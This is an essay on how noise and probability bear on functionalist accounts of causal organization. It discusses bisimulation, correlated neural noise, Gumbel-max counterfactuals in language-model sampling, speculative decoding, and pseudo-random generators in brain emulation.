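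Suppose one device alternates between two states, labeled 0 and 1, while another cycles through four states, P, Q, R and S, whose labels also alternate between 0 and 1. The two are bisimilar, with P and R matching the first device's 0 and Q and S matching its 1. They are not isomorphic, because one has twice as many states. On Chalmers's account, the four-state device implements the two-state automaton, since one may group P with R and Q with S, but the two-state device has too few states to implement the four-state automaton. If bisimulation is enough for implementation, the two-state device does implement the four-state automaton.

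Scheutz accepts that implementation no longer distinguishes bisimilar systems that are isomorphic from those that are not, so a system's causal complexity can differ from the complexity of the computation it implements. He thinks this does not affect computationalism, the view that cognition is computation, but says the consequences for functionalism are unclear and need more work.

Bisimulation compares states only by their labels and what comes after them, but functionalists usually define a mental state by its causes as well as its effects. This is likely to be a difficulty. Suppose an automaton enters state u only after an injury and state v only after a loud noise, and that u and v have the same label and lead to all later states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation can merge them. A functionalist could reply that u and v are one mental state with two possible causes, because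 their effects are the same, including any later memory or report. But someone who thinks that being caused by injury is part of what makes a state pain will need a criterion finer than bisimulation to keep u and v apart.

Sprevak also thinks that translation loses important structure, but he attributes the loss to Chalmers's own format. A Turing machine separates the data on its tape from the control in its head. Chalmers can rewrite the machine as a CSA by turning the head and each square of the tape into components, but Sprevak argues that the CSA then has no distinction between data and control. He concludes that an input-output match between the two does not prove that the translation preserves the method of computation. If he is right, even an exact match between CSAs might leave out part of how a system works. Scheutz has the opposite objection, that isomorphism distinguishes too much.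 Whether a functionalist should accept bisimulation therefore depends on which features of a process belong to its causal organization, a question the mathematics cannot settle.

### Noise in several parts at once

Bisimulation as defined above compares only total states. A criterion for brains should also require the matching to respect components, so that each neuron or synapse in the brain has a counterpart in the emulation. But separate probability tables for the parts do not determine their joint probabilities, as we saw with the two noisy bits that share a disturbance.

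If two neurons each fire with probability 0.5 at the next step, they fire together with probability 0.25 when their noise is independent and 0.5 when a single random event determines both. The probability q that both fire can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Each neuron fires alone with probability 0.5 − q, and neither fires with probability q. The correlation between the neurons is 4q − 1. A correlation of 0.12, like the average that Zohary and colleagues measured over longer periods in monkeys, would correspond to q = 0.28.

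Such differences can change how often other neurons fire. A third neuron that fires only when it receives a spike from both neurons will fire on a quarter of the steps in the independent case, on half of them in the fully shared case, and never if q is 0.

Matching the firing probabilities of every pair of neurons is not enough either. Let A and B fire independently with probability 0.5, and let C fire exactly when one of them fires and the other doesn't. C also fires half the time, and each pair fires together with probability 0.25, just as if all three neurons were independent. But all three never fire together, while three independent neurons would do so one time in eight.

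The first of two ways to close the gap is to use a joint transition table for the total state, as in the definition that combined Putnam's account with Chalmers's. This table captures every correlation, but it is very large. For ten two-valued components, separate tables need ten numbers for each present state and input, while a joint table needs 2^10 − 1 = 1,023. No one could write down the table for a whole brain, although the brain might still have a definite probability for every entry.

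The alternative is an explicit independence condition. It requires that, once the present state and the input are given, the components' next values be independent:

p(S′ | S, I) = p_1(S′_1 | S, I) × p_2(S′_2 | S, I) × ... × p_n(S′_n | S, I),

where S′_i is the next value of component i. The separate tables now determine everything. Shared noise has to appear as a component in its own right. For the two neurons that always fire together, one adds a component D that is on with probability 0.5 at each step, and has both neurons fire at the next step exactly when D is on. Given D, nothing about the neurons is random, so the condition holds, and the neurons still fire together half the time.

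The independence condition suits functionalism well because it treats a common cause as part of the pattern of interaction. It also requires more detail than a joint table does. If a change in blood chemistry makes thousands of neurons vary together, an automaton that satisfies the condition must include the blood chemistry or some substitute for it. A joint table is easier to match because it can record the correlation without its source, but two systems could then share a table even though their parts vary together for different reasons.

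Independent noise is different from the independence that Mallah requires of a computation's parts, or "substates". He requires it to rule out mappings that do the computing themselves. For example, if each weight in a set is twice as heavy as the one before, the pointer of a scale shows exactly which weights are on it. A sufficiently contrived mapping could then interpret the pointer's position as the answer to whether a number is prime, so that even an empty scale would count as computing that 17 is prime.

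Mallah's remedy limits what the physical variables behind one substate may reveal about the others. One of his rules is that they should not reveal the values of other substates at the same step. Taken literally, this could disqualify two neurons whose noise is fully shared, because the state of either would reveal whether the other was firing. That seems too strict for cells that are physically separate and could have behaved differently under a different disturbance. Mallah describes his basic rules as sufficient but not necessary, and he designed them to solve a problem about mappings. An account of probabilistic implementation needs some rule like his to ensure that the parts are real, and a joint table or an independence condition to describe their noise.

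### Degrees of matching

All of these criteria require probabilities to match exactly. A unit that flips with probability 0.101 is not bisimilar to the noisy bit, which flips with probability 0.1, and no one will ever know the release probability of a synapse precisely enough to establish an exact match. Putnam expected the transition probabilities of different species to be only more or less similar. Making "more or less similar" precise requires a measure of distance.

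One such measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1. For a single step of these two units it is 0.001, but it grows with the length of the run because small differences in the number of flips accumulate. It is about 0.013 over 100 steps and about 0.9 over a million, when an observer could usually tell which unit produced a given run. A million steps would take less than 17 minutes if each step lasted a millisecond.

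The total variation distance between the label sequences of the early machine and the late one is 0, so it cannot distinguish the two machines. Josée Desharnais, Vineet Gupta, Radha Jagadeesan and Prakash Panangaden developed behavioural metrics, which can distinguish them. In a behavioural metric, bisimilar states have distance 0 and almost bisimilar states are close together.

A standard way to construct one works backwards from successors. States with different labels are at distance 1. For states with the same label, find the cheapest way of rearranging one state's next-step probabilities into the other's, where moving probability between two states costs the distance between them. Then multiply the result by a discount factor, c, between 0 and 1, which makes later differences count for less. For two units whose flip probabilities differ by δ, the distance d between their 0 states satisfies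 d = c[(1 − δ)d + δ], since a fraction 1 − δ of the probability can move between matching states and the rest must move between states with different labels. This gives

d = cδ / (1 − c(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.001, the distance is about 0.009 for c = 0.9 and about 0.09 for c = 0.99. With no discount it is 1, however small δ is, because a long enough run will reveal any difference. The early and late machines, by contrast, are at distance 0.5 with no discount, because they run for only two steps.

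A behavioural metric therefore gives no single natural answer to how similar two minds' organizations are, because someone has to decide how far ahead to look and what distance is acceptable. Using "close enough" as a standard of sameness raises a further problem. If units with flip probabilities of 0.10 and 0.11 are close enough to share an organization, and so are units with 0.11 and 0.12, the units with 0.10 and 0.12 may still be too far apart. But if the first organization is the same as the second, and the second is the same as the third, then the first must be the same as the third. A functionalist could respond that minds, like organizations, can be more or less alike, and give up the idea that a tolerance defines one exact type of mind.

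Neuroscientists face a related problem when they compare recordings from noisy systems. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (Nejatbakhsh et al., 2024) addresses it with optimal transport, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. The paper draws on work on causal and adapted versions of optimal transport, which take into account the order of events in time.

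The order matters when an early sign is small. Suppose the early machine's middle state reads +0.01 before an outcome of +1, or −0.01 before an outcome of −1. The late machine's middle state always reads 0, and its outcome is then +1 or −1 with equal probability. Ordinary transport can pair each of the early machine's trajectories with the late trajectory that has the same outcome, so that paired trajectories differ by only 0.01. That pairing uses information about the future, because the late machine's middle state does not indicate which outcome is coming. Adapted transport does not allow this. Once the early machine reads +0.01, its outcome is certain to be +1, while the late machine's is still open. The outcomes will differ by 2 half the time, so the average difference between paired trajectories rises to 1.01.

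Adapted transport still depends on the tiny middle reading to separate the two machines. If M1 and M2 look identical in the recording, both machines produce exactly the same distribution of recordings, and any distance between those distributions is 0. A behavioural metric would still separate the machines, but computing it requires the full transition table, which a recording of activity does not supply. To show that an emulation and a brain are bisimilar, or nearly so, a researcher would need to know what each would do from its internal states, including states that look the same from outside.

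## Different mechanisms that produce the same probabilities

The table for the noisy bit gives the probability of a flip but not how the flip happens. Anyone who builds a noisy bit has to choose a mechanism, meaning a procedure that produces the next value from the present value and some source of randomness. Many mechanisms fit the same table. Probabilistic bisimulation and the distances between automata cannot distinguish these mechanisms, because both compare only the probabilities of moving between states. A functionalist therefore has to decide whether a system's causal organization consists only of those probabilities or also includes the mechanism that produces them.

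### Separating the rule from the randomness

We can rewrite any table of transition probabilities as a fixed function of the present state and an independent random number. For a finite table, we divide the line from 0 to 1 into one piece for each possible next state, with lengths equal to the probabilities in the present state's row. We then draw a number U uniformly from the line and move to the state whose piece contains it, so U is the only source of chance.

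Mathematicians call the general result the functional representation lemma, or noise outsourcing. *Generative Modeling* (2025) states that for nearly any pair of random quantities X and Y that come up in practice, there is a function g and a uniform random number Z, independent of X, such that Y = g(X, Z) with probability 1. The quantities can be continuous, such as the voltage of a neuron, or discrete. The function g need not be smooth, and the noise need not be uniform. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) uses noise that follows a bell curve and notes that any real-valued noise works if no single value has a positive probability.

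A description in this form is a structural causal model. Each next state is a fixed function of the present state and a separate random variable. The lemma does not determine the function, and usually many would work.

At least two natural mechanisms give the noisy bit the same probabilities. The flip mechanism draws U and flips the bit if U is below 0.1. The coin-toss mechanism leaves the bit alone with probability 0.8, and otherwise replaces it with the result of a fair coin toss. Half of the tosses give the value the bit already had, so the bit flips with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. Written as a function of U, the coin-toss mechanism sets the bit to 0 if U is below 0.1, to 1 if U is between 0.1 and 0.2, and otherwise leaves it unchanged.

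The two mechanisms give different results when two copies start from opposite values and use the same random numbers. Under the flip mechanism, both copies flip or neither does, so their values always differ. Under the coin-toss mechanism, the first toss gives both copies the same value, and their values match from then on. They still differ after ten steps only if no toss has occurred, which has probability 0.8^10, or about 0.11. Running two random systems on related draws is called a coupling.

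These two mechanisms are the ends of a range. Under any function, each draw keeps the bit's value, swaps it, sets it to 0 or sets it to 1. Let s be the probability of a swap. A 0 becomes a 1 if the draw swaps it or sets it to 1, so to match the table, s and the probability of "set to 1" must add up to 0.1. The same is true of s and the probability of "set to 0". The probability of "keep" is therefore 0.8 + s, where s can be anything from 0 to 0.1. If two copies with opposite values receive the same draw, they still have opposite values after the step with probability 0.8 + 2s.

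A third mechanism falls between the others. It draws two independent numbers at each step and uses one if the bit is 0 and the other if the bit is 1.

| Mechanism | Keep | Swap | Set to 0 | Set to 1 | Chance that two copies are still apart after ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Coin toss | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |
| Two numbers | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

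Comparisons like these can be made with random dynamical systems, which draw a complete map at each step, assigning a next state to every possible present state. *Synchronization and random attractors for reaction jump processes* (2022) distinguishes the system's one-point motion, the behaviour of a single trajectory, from its two-point motion, which compares trajectories that start in different states under the same noise. Transition probabilities determine only the one-point motion, so *Synchronization in discrete-time, discrete-state Random Dynamical Systems* (2019) treats a random dynamical system as a more refined model than the corresponding Markov chain. Two trajectories that reach the same state at the same time stay together from then on, which *Desynchronization of Random Dynamical System under Perturbation by an Intrinsic Noise* (2018) calls synchronization. Noisy bits synchronize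 under the coin-toss mechanism but never under the flip mechanism.

### Interventions and the same noise

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal reasoning. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) summarizes them and then applies them to text. Association concerns patterns one can observe without interfering. Intervention concerns what happens when someone changes a variable. Counterfactuals concern what would have happened on a particular past occasion if something had been different.

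The three mechanisms for the noisy bit give the same probabilities at the first two levels. With each one, an observer sees the bit flip on a tenth of the steps, and if an experimenter sets the bit to 1, it stays at 1 on the next step with probability 0.9. Repeating these observations and interventions therefore can't reveal which mechanism is inside.

The mechanisms differ in their counterfactuals. Suppose the bit was 0 and has just become 1, and we want to know what would have happened if it had started that step at 1. In Pearl's method, we infer the noise from what happened, change the state, and apply the function again with the same noise. Under the flip mechanism, U must have been below 0.1, so the bit would have flipped to 0. Under the coin-toss mechanism, U must have been between 0.1 and 0.2, so the bit would have stayed at 1. Under the mechanism with two separate numbers, the number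 used carries no information about the other, so the bit would have stayed at 1 with probability 0.9.

In general, the probability that the bit would have ended at 0 is s divided by 0.1, which can be anything from 0 to 1, so the table puts no limits on the answer. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2025) gives a similar example with a binary input and a binary output, where one choice of hidden variable makes a counterfactual outcome certain and another makes it impossible.

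More data on transitions would not help, because each step shows what a particular draw did to a 0 or what it did to a 1, but never both. An engineer who has stored U can rerun the step from the other value with the same U, much as Nolte and colleagues did with their simulated cortex. But this test requires controlling the noise as well as the state, which no one can do in a real synapse.

### Gumbel-max as a way to choose

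*Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (Oberst and Sontag, 2019) presents a way to check treatment policies that a computer has learned from hospital records. A doctor might ask whether a patient who died would have lived under the learned policy. The learned model gives the transition probabilities for each treatment, but answering a question about one patient also requires a mechanism.

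In their example, the outcome a patient would have had under another treatment depends on the arbitrary order in which we place the outcomes on the line from 0 to 1. One treatment leads to outcomes 1, 2, 3 and 4 with probabilities 0.25, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.2, and the other with probabilities 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. A patient received the first treatment and had outcome 2. If we divide the line in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, then U was between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the other treatment, that interval belongs to outcome 3, so the patient would have had outcome 3. If we put outcome 4 before outcome 3, the same interval belongs to outcome 4. Both orders reproduce the probabilities for both treatments exactly.

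The answer "outcome 3" is odd, because the change of treatment makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag propose a condition called counterfactual stability to exclude it. Under this condition, a change can replace outcome i with outcome j only if it multiplies j's probability by more than i's. In the example, the change multiplies the probability of outcome 2 by 1, of outcome 3 by about 0.83, and of outcome 4 by 2.5. The patient would therefore have had either outcome 2 or outcome 4.

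A mechanism that meets this condition is the Gumbel-max model. For each outcome i, it draws a uniform number u_i and computes

g_i = −log(−log u_i),

which follows what statisticians call a Gumbel distribution. It then picks the outcome with the largest value of log p_i + g_i, where p_i is the outcome's probability. Each outcome wins with probability exactly p_i.

We can picture this as giving each outcome an alarm clock that goes off after a random time, sooner on average if the outcome is more probable. The outcome whose alarm goes off first is the one that occurs. *Strong Functional Representation Lemma and Applications to Coding Theorems* (2017) uses a construction of this kind to prove a stronger version of the functional representation lemma. If the probabilities change but the noise stays the same, another outcome can replace the original one only if its probability has grown relative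 to the original's. In the example with two treatments, the patient gets outcome 2 again with probability 0.77 and outcome 4 with probability 0.23.

Under this model, the mechanism of the noisy bit depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose they are "the next value is 0" and "the next value is 1". Counterfactual stability then rules out swaps, where the same noise would turn a 0 into a 1 and a 1 into a 0. This is because a bit that is already 1 is more likely to be 1 next than a bit that is 0. With no swaps, s is 0, which gives the coin-toss mechanism. If we instead call the outcomes "keep" and "flip", their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 whatever the present value, so the same noise must always produce the same outcome. That gives the flip mechanism. To apply Gumbel-max, we therefore need both the table of probabilities and a decision about what counts as the same outcome in two different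 situations.

Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that data alone cannot distinguish their mechanism from any other that reproduces the same probabilities, but they defend it as intuitive and useful. To illustrate its use, they simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status, then learned a policy from the remaining records. Standard evaluation methods rated this policy above the one that had produced the records, although the learned policy was worse.

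Replaying the patients with Gumbel-max noise gave an equally optimistic average, but it also identified the 10 percent of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would most likely have lived. One such patient's record showed that the learned policy would have stopped treatment while glucose was dangerously low, because the model could not take glucose into account. The replay helped find an error in the transition table, but it did not test the mechanism, which the researchers had assumed from the start.

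### Choosing the next word

Language models make good test cases because their probabilities are explicit. A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, a neural network deterministically computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure, the sampler, randomly selects one token using these probabilities and adds it to the text, and the network repeats the calculation on the longer text. Unlike with a synapse, engineers can read the probabilities and replace the sampler without changing them.

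The most familiar method, inverse-cumulative sampling, uses the recipe with the line from 0 to 1. It puts the vocabulary in a fixed order, adds up the probabilities until the running total passes U, and selects the token that took the total past U. It needs one random number for each token it generates. A Gumbel-max sampler needs one for every token in the vocabulary each time it generates a token. It adds each random number to the corresponding token's log probability and selects the token with the largest sum.

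Speculative decoding produces the same probabilities in a more roundabout way. A large network is slow, so a smaller and cheaper one proposes several tokens in advance, and the large network then checks them. Let q(x) be the probability that the small network gives to token x, and p(x) the probability that the large network gives to it. The sampler draws x from q and accepts it with probability

min(1, p(x)/q(x)).

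If the large network rejects a proposed token x, it discards the remaining proposals and draws a replacement from the distribution proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), which includes only tokens to which the small network gave too little probability.

Suppose the small network gives "sea", "sky" and "sun" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the large one gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sampler always accepts "sea" and "sky" and accepts "sun" half the time. It therefore rejects a proposal with probability 0.1, and the replacement is always "sea", the only token with a higher probability under the large network. "Sea" comes out with probability 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6, "sky" with 0.3 and "sun" with 0.1, the same probabilities that the large network gives.

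In general, the chance of proposing x and accepting it is the smaller of p(x) and q(x). If p(x) is larger, the replacements add the missing p(x) − q(x). *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2022) and *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling* (2023) both contain this proof for single tokens, and *A Theoretical Perspective for Speculative Decoding Algorithm* (2024) extends it to whole sequences. The small network affects how quickly the text appears and which text a given set of random numbers produces, but not the probability of any text.

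*Speculative Speculative Decoding* (2026) explains that the chance of accepting a proposal is the sum of the smaller of p(x) and q(x) over all tokens. This equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. *On the SPOT* (2026), which applies the same rule to language models that can fill in text out of order, points out that no coupling of two distributions can make them agree more often. The noisy bit's next value is 0 or 1 with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 if its present value is 0, and 0.1 and 0.9 if its present value is 1. These two distributions are at distance 0.8, so two copies with opposite values can agree after one step with probability at most 0.2, which the coin-toss mechanism achieves.

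To compare the samplers, we can treat the four outcomes in Oberst and Sontag's example as four tokens, with one set of probabilities for the original text and another for an edited version. We can also use the acceptance rule to pair the two draws, with the original token as the proposal.

| Mechanism | If the original token was 2, the token for the edited text is | How often the two tokens agree overall |
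|---|---|---|
| Inverse-cumulative, order 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Inverse-cumulative, order 1, 2, 4, 3 | 4 | 0.45 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 with probability 0.77, 4 with probability 0.23 | 0.60 |
| Acceptance rule | 2 | 0.70 |

All four mechanisms give each version of the text exactly the right probabilities. A reader who saw many samples of both versions, but didn't know which samples shared noise, could not tell which mechanism produced them.

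### Replaying generated text

Since 2024, researchers have used this freedom to ask what a language model would have written in slightly different circumstances. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that says its favourite colour is blue and adds that blue is the colour of the sea. To see how the answer would have continued if the colour had been purple, one can change the word and let the model generate the rest, but with fresh noise the continuation may have little in common with the original. In the paper's illustration, reusing the original noise gives a sentence with the same structure, about the colour of lavender.

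Their method needs the noise from the original run. Storing a Gumbel number for every token in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so they store the random number generator's internal state at each step and recompute the numbers from it. Reusing the seed would not be enough, because the second run starts with a different number of tokens and the random numbers would no longer line up with the same positions in the text. The simulated synapses of Nolte and colleagues had a similar problem after an extra spike. In both cases, "the same noise" is well defined only if someone has specified which number belongs to which event.

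Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on two models, Llama 3 8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B-Instruct. They generated answers to 2,000 questions, then twice per answer replaced one randomly chosen token and regenerated the rest. Turning the new text into the old took fewer edits when they reused the original noise than when they used fresh noise. For Llama, they also tried inverse-cumulative sampling in place of Gumbel-max. Reusing the noise again kept the text closer to the original than fresh noise did, but not as close as with Gumbel-max. The network and its probabilities were the same for both sampling methods, so this difference comes entirely from the function that uses the noise to choose tokens.

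Even with the same noise, two texts that differ in one early word eventually diverge. When the researchers changed a ship captain's name in a story from Lyra to Maeve, the story continued word for word for a while and then came to a different ending. Noisy bits stay together once they meet because their states are then identical, but the two texts never return to identical states because the network takes the whole text as its input. Its probabilities can remain slightly different at every later step, and sooner or later the difference changes a token.

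Chatzi and colleagues also had the models invent census records, changed the sex of each fictional person, and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. With Llama, the original men and women had the same median income. Yet most of the men would have had the same or a lower income if they had been women, and most of the women the same or a higher income if they had been men. The average effect of changing someone's sex depends only on the probabilities, so any correct sampler would give the same average over many runs. The proportion of people whose income would have stayed the same also depends on the sampler, so it can't be attributed to the model alone.

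Ravfogel and colleagues edit a language model and ask what a sentence written by the original model would have been if the edited model had written it. Since they don't have the original noise, they sample Gumbel values that are consistent with the sentence and run the edited model with those values. One edit was meant only to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. For 500 prompts taken from ordinary Wikipedia sentences, which mostly had nothing to do with the Louvre, the replayed text differed from the original by about 10 to 15 percent. Other methods of changing a model had larger side effects. These differences show real side effects, because an edit that left the model's probabilities for a sentence and its possible continuations unchanged would have reproduced the sentence under any sampler. But their measured size depends on the choice of Gumbel noise as well as on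 the edit.

Ravfogel and colleagues justify that choice by precedent. In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone modelled a choice between options by adding independent noise to the value of each and picking the option with the largest sum. For a model of this kind to match a language model's probabilities, the noise has to be Gumbel noise. But Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are also natural, and that two models can agree about every intervention and still disagree about counterfactuals. Chatzi and colleagues cite criticism that counterfactual stability suits only some applications, and that it can allow counterfactuals it was meant to exclude.

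Later work has extended the method. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) runs two different models on shared noise, so that chance affects both similarly and comparing them takes fewer samples. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) replays noise to produce altered versions of students' writing. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (2026) applies the idea to a language model that acts in an environment, to work out what would have happened if the user had given it a different instruction. The method exactly replays the recorded noise in the model's own choices, but the environment's noise is hidden, so a neural network estimates it from what the environment did.

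Beckers thinks most of this machinery is unnecessary. On his account, a language model is a family of probability distributions, and the sampler is an implementation detail. Under what he calls the simple semantics, we learn what the model might have written in response to a different prompt by giving it that prompt, as many times as we like. The original output shows only what followed from the original prompt. He accepts that closeness to the original text is useful for some purposes, such as comparing models, but thinks it unhelpful for others. For example, someone looking for a small change to a prompt that would have led to a very different answer does not want a method that favours similar answers.

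He contrasts two ways of interpreting a language model. The literal interpretation includes the pseudo-random generator that the computer uses, which makes the process deterministic. The idealized interpretation treats each token as genuinely random and ignores how the computer produced it. He argues that the Gumbel method fits neither, because it assumes that one can replace the sampler without changing the language model, yet treats the model as a deterministic function of Gumbel noise. He thinks Pearl's theory is meant for deterministic systems whose randomness reflects our ignorance, and he does not consider it mistaken.

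For the noisy bit, Beckers's approach gives the same probabilities as the mechanism with two separate random numbers. In both, what happened to a 0 is no evidence about what would have happened to a 1, and if the imagined bit ever reaches the same value as the real one, it follows the real one from then on. But Beckers's approach does not assume that the system contains an unused second random number.

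### Where organization might end

These examples support two readings of what a probabilistic system's causal organization includes. On one reading, it ends at the probabilities. Putnam's account fits this well, because his table contains nothing about how the probabilities arise. The three noisy bits then have the same organization, and so do a language model with an inverse-cumulative sampler and the same model with a Gumbel-max sampler, as long as we describe them by the text they have produced so far. (A more detailed description of speculative decoding would also have to mention the small network.)

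On the other reading, organization includes the function that uses the noise. Chalmers's conditionals can lead a functionalist to this reading. In a machine, the source of the noise is a physical part with its own states, which someone could set by hand. The conditional "if the bit were 0 and the source read 0.05, the bit would become 1" is true of the flip mechanism but false of the coin-toss mechanism, which would set the bit to 0. The two machines therefore implement different CSAs once the source counts as a component.

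The difference matters if the bit serves as a memory. Under the coin-toss mechanism, one step in five erases the bit's value, and the probability of no erasure in ten steps is 0.11. The flip mechanism never erases the value, because anyone who knew the random numbers could count the flips and recover the original. Yet under both mechanisms, the final value matches the original with probability (1 + 0.8^10)/2, or about 0.55. The two bits are equally good memories if remembering only requires that the past event make the present state more likely, but not if it requires that the present state would have been different on this occasion without the past event.

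A supporter of the broader reading would need to say when two functions count as the same. The formula cannot matter, since replacing U with 1 − U changes it without changing anything of interest. Only the probability of each complete map from present states to next states stays the same under all such relabelling. For the noisy bit, these are the probabilities of "keep", "swap", "set to 0" and "set to 1". A unit with ten states has 10^10 possible maps. A brain would have vastly more, and recordings of neural activity could not determine their probabilities, because each moment shows the result for only one present state.

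It would be demanding to require an emulation to reproduce the function that determines whether a synapse releases a vesicle, as well as the probability of release. A programmer might make a simulated synapse release a vesicle whenever a random number falls below the release probability. If some change in the cell raised that probability from 0.1 to 0.5, every spike that had released a vesicle would still release one, given the same random numbers. In a real synapse, the same change might alter the motion of the molecules so much that some of those spikes would no longer release one. The simulated synapse would then have the right release probability in both conditions but the wrong function, and no ordinary experiment on synapses would reveal the error.

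For brains, it seems more reasonable to stop at the probabilities. Sameness of mind then doesn't depend on facts that no intervention on neurons could reveal. Stopping there also avoids a problem that arises if the molecular events behind vesicle release involve pure chance rather than deterministic laws. In that case, there may be no fact about what each synapse would have done from a slightly different state, and the broader reading would require an emulation to copy a function that the brain doesn't have.

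## How a pseudo-random generator replaces noise

If a brain's causal organization includes nothing finer than its transition probabilities, a deterministic emulation has to reproduce those probabilities using fixed rules. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, described a digital computer with a random element, which might have an instruction to throw a die and store the result. He remarked that one cannot normally tell by observing a machine whether it has a random element, because a machine without one could produce a similar effect by making its choices depend on the digits of π.

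The digits of π look patternless, but an observer who suspected that a machine was using them to make its choices could check by comparing the choices with the digits. Whether a machine seems random therefore depends on which tests the observer can run. Later work on pseudo-random generators made this idea precise.

### What random machines can compute

*Computability by Probabilistic Machines* (de Leeuw, Moore and colleagues, 1956) asks whether a machine with a random element can produce anything that a deterministic machine cannot. A random device supplies the machine with an endless tape of 0s and 1s, where each symbol is a 1 with probability p, and the machine prints symbols as it reads. In one of the paper's definitions, the machine enumerates a set if it eventually prints each member with probability greater than ½ and each non-member with probability at most ½.

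They proved that if a program can compute the digits of p, as it can for p = ½, then a deterministic machine can list every set that a random machine can enumerate in this way. To do so, the deterministic machine runs the random machine's program on all 2^n tapes of each length n and adds up the probabilities of the tapes on which a given symbol has appeared. It prints the symbol once the total for some length passes ½.

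The result changes if no program can compute p. A random machine can then estimate p from the frequency of 1s and print digits that no deterministic machine could list. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, gives an example in which the machine reads the first 100^s symbols to get the s-th binary digit. The tenth digit would take 10^20 draws, or about three billion years at a thousand draws a second. A vesicle release probability might well be uncomputable, but this would make no practical difference to a brain.

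A fair coin tossed forever will almost certainly produce an uncomputable sequence, so Phillips objects that the theorem seems to be nonsense. But each particular uncomputable sequence has probability zero, so nobody could rely on a coin-tossing machine to print any given one.

The theorem has little bearing on emulation in practice. It concerns infinite lists and does not address speed, and the deterministic machine in the argument runs every possible tape, whereas an emulation runs only one. Phillips also quotes the mathematician John Conway's 1971 remark that deterministic theory can include chance by "adding new input facilities accessible only to gremlins". In an emulation, a pseudo-random generator supplies that extra input.

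### From a seed to a flip

The seed sets the generator's initial internal state. At each step, an update rule computes the next state from the current one, and an output rule turns the state into a number between 0 and 1. The program then compares this number with the probability of the event it is simulating.

*Improving Random Number Generators in the Monte Carlo simulations via twisting and combining* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2008) describes the linear congruential generator, which is simple and very common. Its best-known version multiplies the state by 16,807, divides by 2^31 − 1 and keeps the remainder as the new state. Dividing the new state by 2^31 − 1 gives a number between 0 and 1. If the seed is 1, and the noisy bit starts at 0 and flips whenever the number is below 0.1, the first seven steps are as follows.

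| Step | Generator's state | Number | Noisy bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16,807 | 0.000008 | flips to 1 |
| 2 | 282,475,249 | 0.132 | stays 1 |
| 3 | 1,622,650,073 | 0.756 | stays 1 |
| 4 | 984,943,658 | 0.459 | stays 1 |
| 5 | 1,144,108,930 | 0.533 | stays 1 |
| 6 | 470,211,272 | 0.219 | stays 1 |
| 7 | 101,027,544 | 0.047 | flips to 0 |

The generator eventually returns to its first state and repeats, in this case after about 2.1 billion steps. If a single noisy bit used one step every millisecond, its flips would begin to repeat after 25 days. A million such bits sharing the generator would use up its cycle in a little over two seconds. Newer generators have much longer cycles.

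The comparison also introduces a rounding error, because the generator can only produce finitely many numbers. A 32-bit generator has 2^32 possible outputs, and a tenth of 2^32 is 429,496,729.6. If the program rounds this down, the noisy bit's flip probability is about 1.4 × 10^−10 too small. Perfectly random 32-bit numbers would cause the same error.

One noisy bit would have to run for more than a hundred million years before the missing flips could be distinguished from chance variation. But a human brain has about 10^14 synapses. If each drew one number a second and had the same error, the total number of releases would be off by one standard deviation after about 13 hours.

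Physicists have already come close to this limit. In *Pushing the Limits of Monte Carlo Simulations for the 3d Ising Model*, Ferrenberg, Xu and Landau (2018) found that rounding a probability to 32 bits shifted the effective temperature of their simulated magnet in the tenth decimal place, an error only 20 times smaller than the statistical error in their largest simulations. They checked their results with a 53-bit generator and concluded that 32 bits would not be enough for more precise work. With 53 bits, the error would take billions of years to show in the synapses from the example above.

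### One stream or many

An emulation has many random parts, and a programmer must decide which pseudo-random number each part gets. In the simplest design, all the parts take numbers from one stream. Suppose each synapse takes the next number whenever a spike reaches it. If an extra spike reaches synapse 12, that synapse uses the number that synapse 13 would have received, and every later draw gets the number after the one it would have had. Activity at one synapse can then affect whether a vesicle is released at another, even if no path in the simulated brain connects them.

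Nolte and colleagues' simulated synapses each had their own sequence, so an extra spike changed only the later draws at the same synapse. A generator based on a counter can remove that dependence too. In 2011, Salmon, Moraes and colleagues, in *Parallel Random Numbers*, proposed computing the n-th number directly from n:

x_n = b_k(n),

where b is a function that scrambles its input thoroughly and k is a key that selects one version of the function. In an emulation, the key could combine the seed with a synapse's identification number, and n could be the time step. The draw for synapse 12 at step 5,000 would then be the same whatever had happened elsewhere, or earlier at synapse 12.

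Salmon and colleagues first used such generators to simulate molecules on Anton, a special-purpose supercomputer. They recommend taking keys and counters from the simulated objects, such as a particle's identification number, so that results do not depend on how many processors share the work. The method also saves memory. The Mersenne Twister, a popular generator of the older kind, needs about 2.5 kilobytes for its state, so a separate one for each of the 36 million synapses in Nolte and colleagues' model would take about 90 gigabytes. A counter-based generator can instead compute each number from the synapse's identification number and the time.

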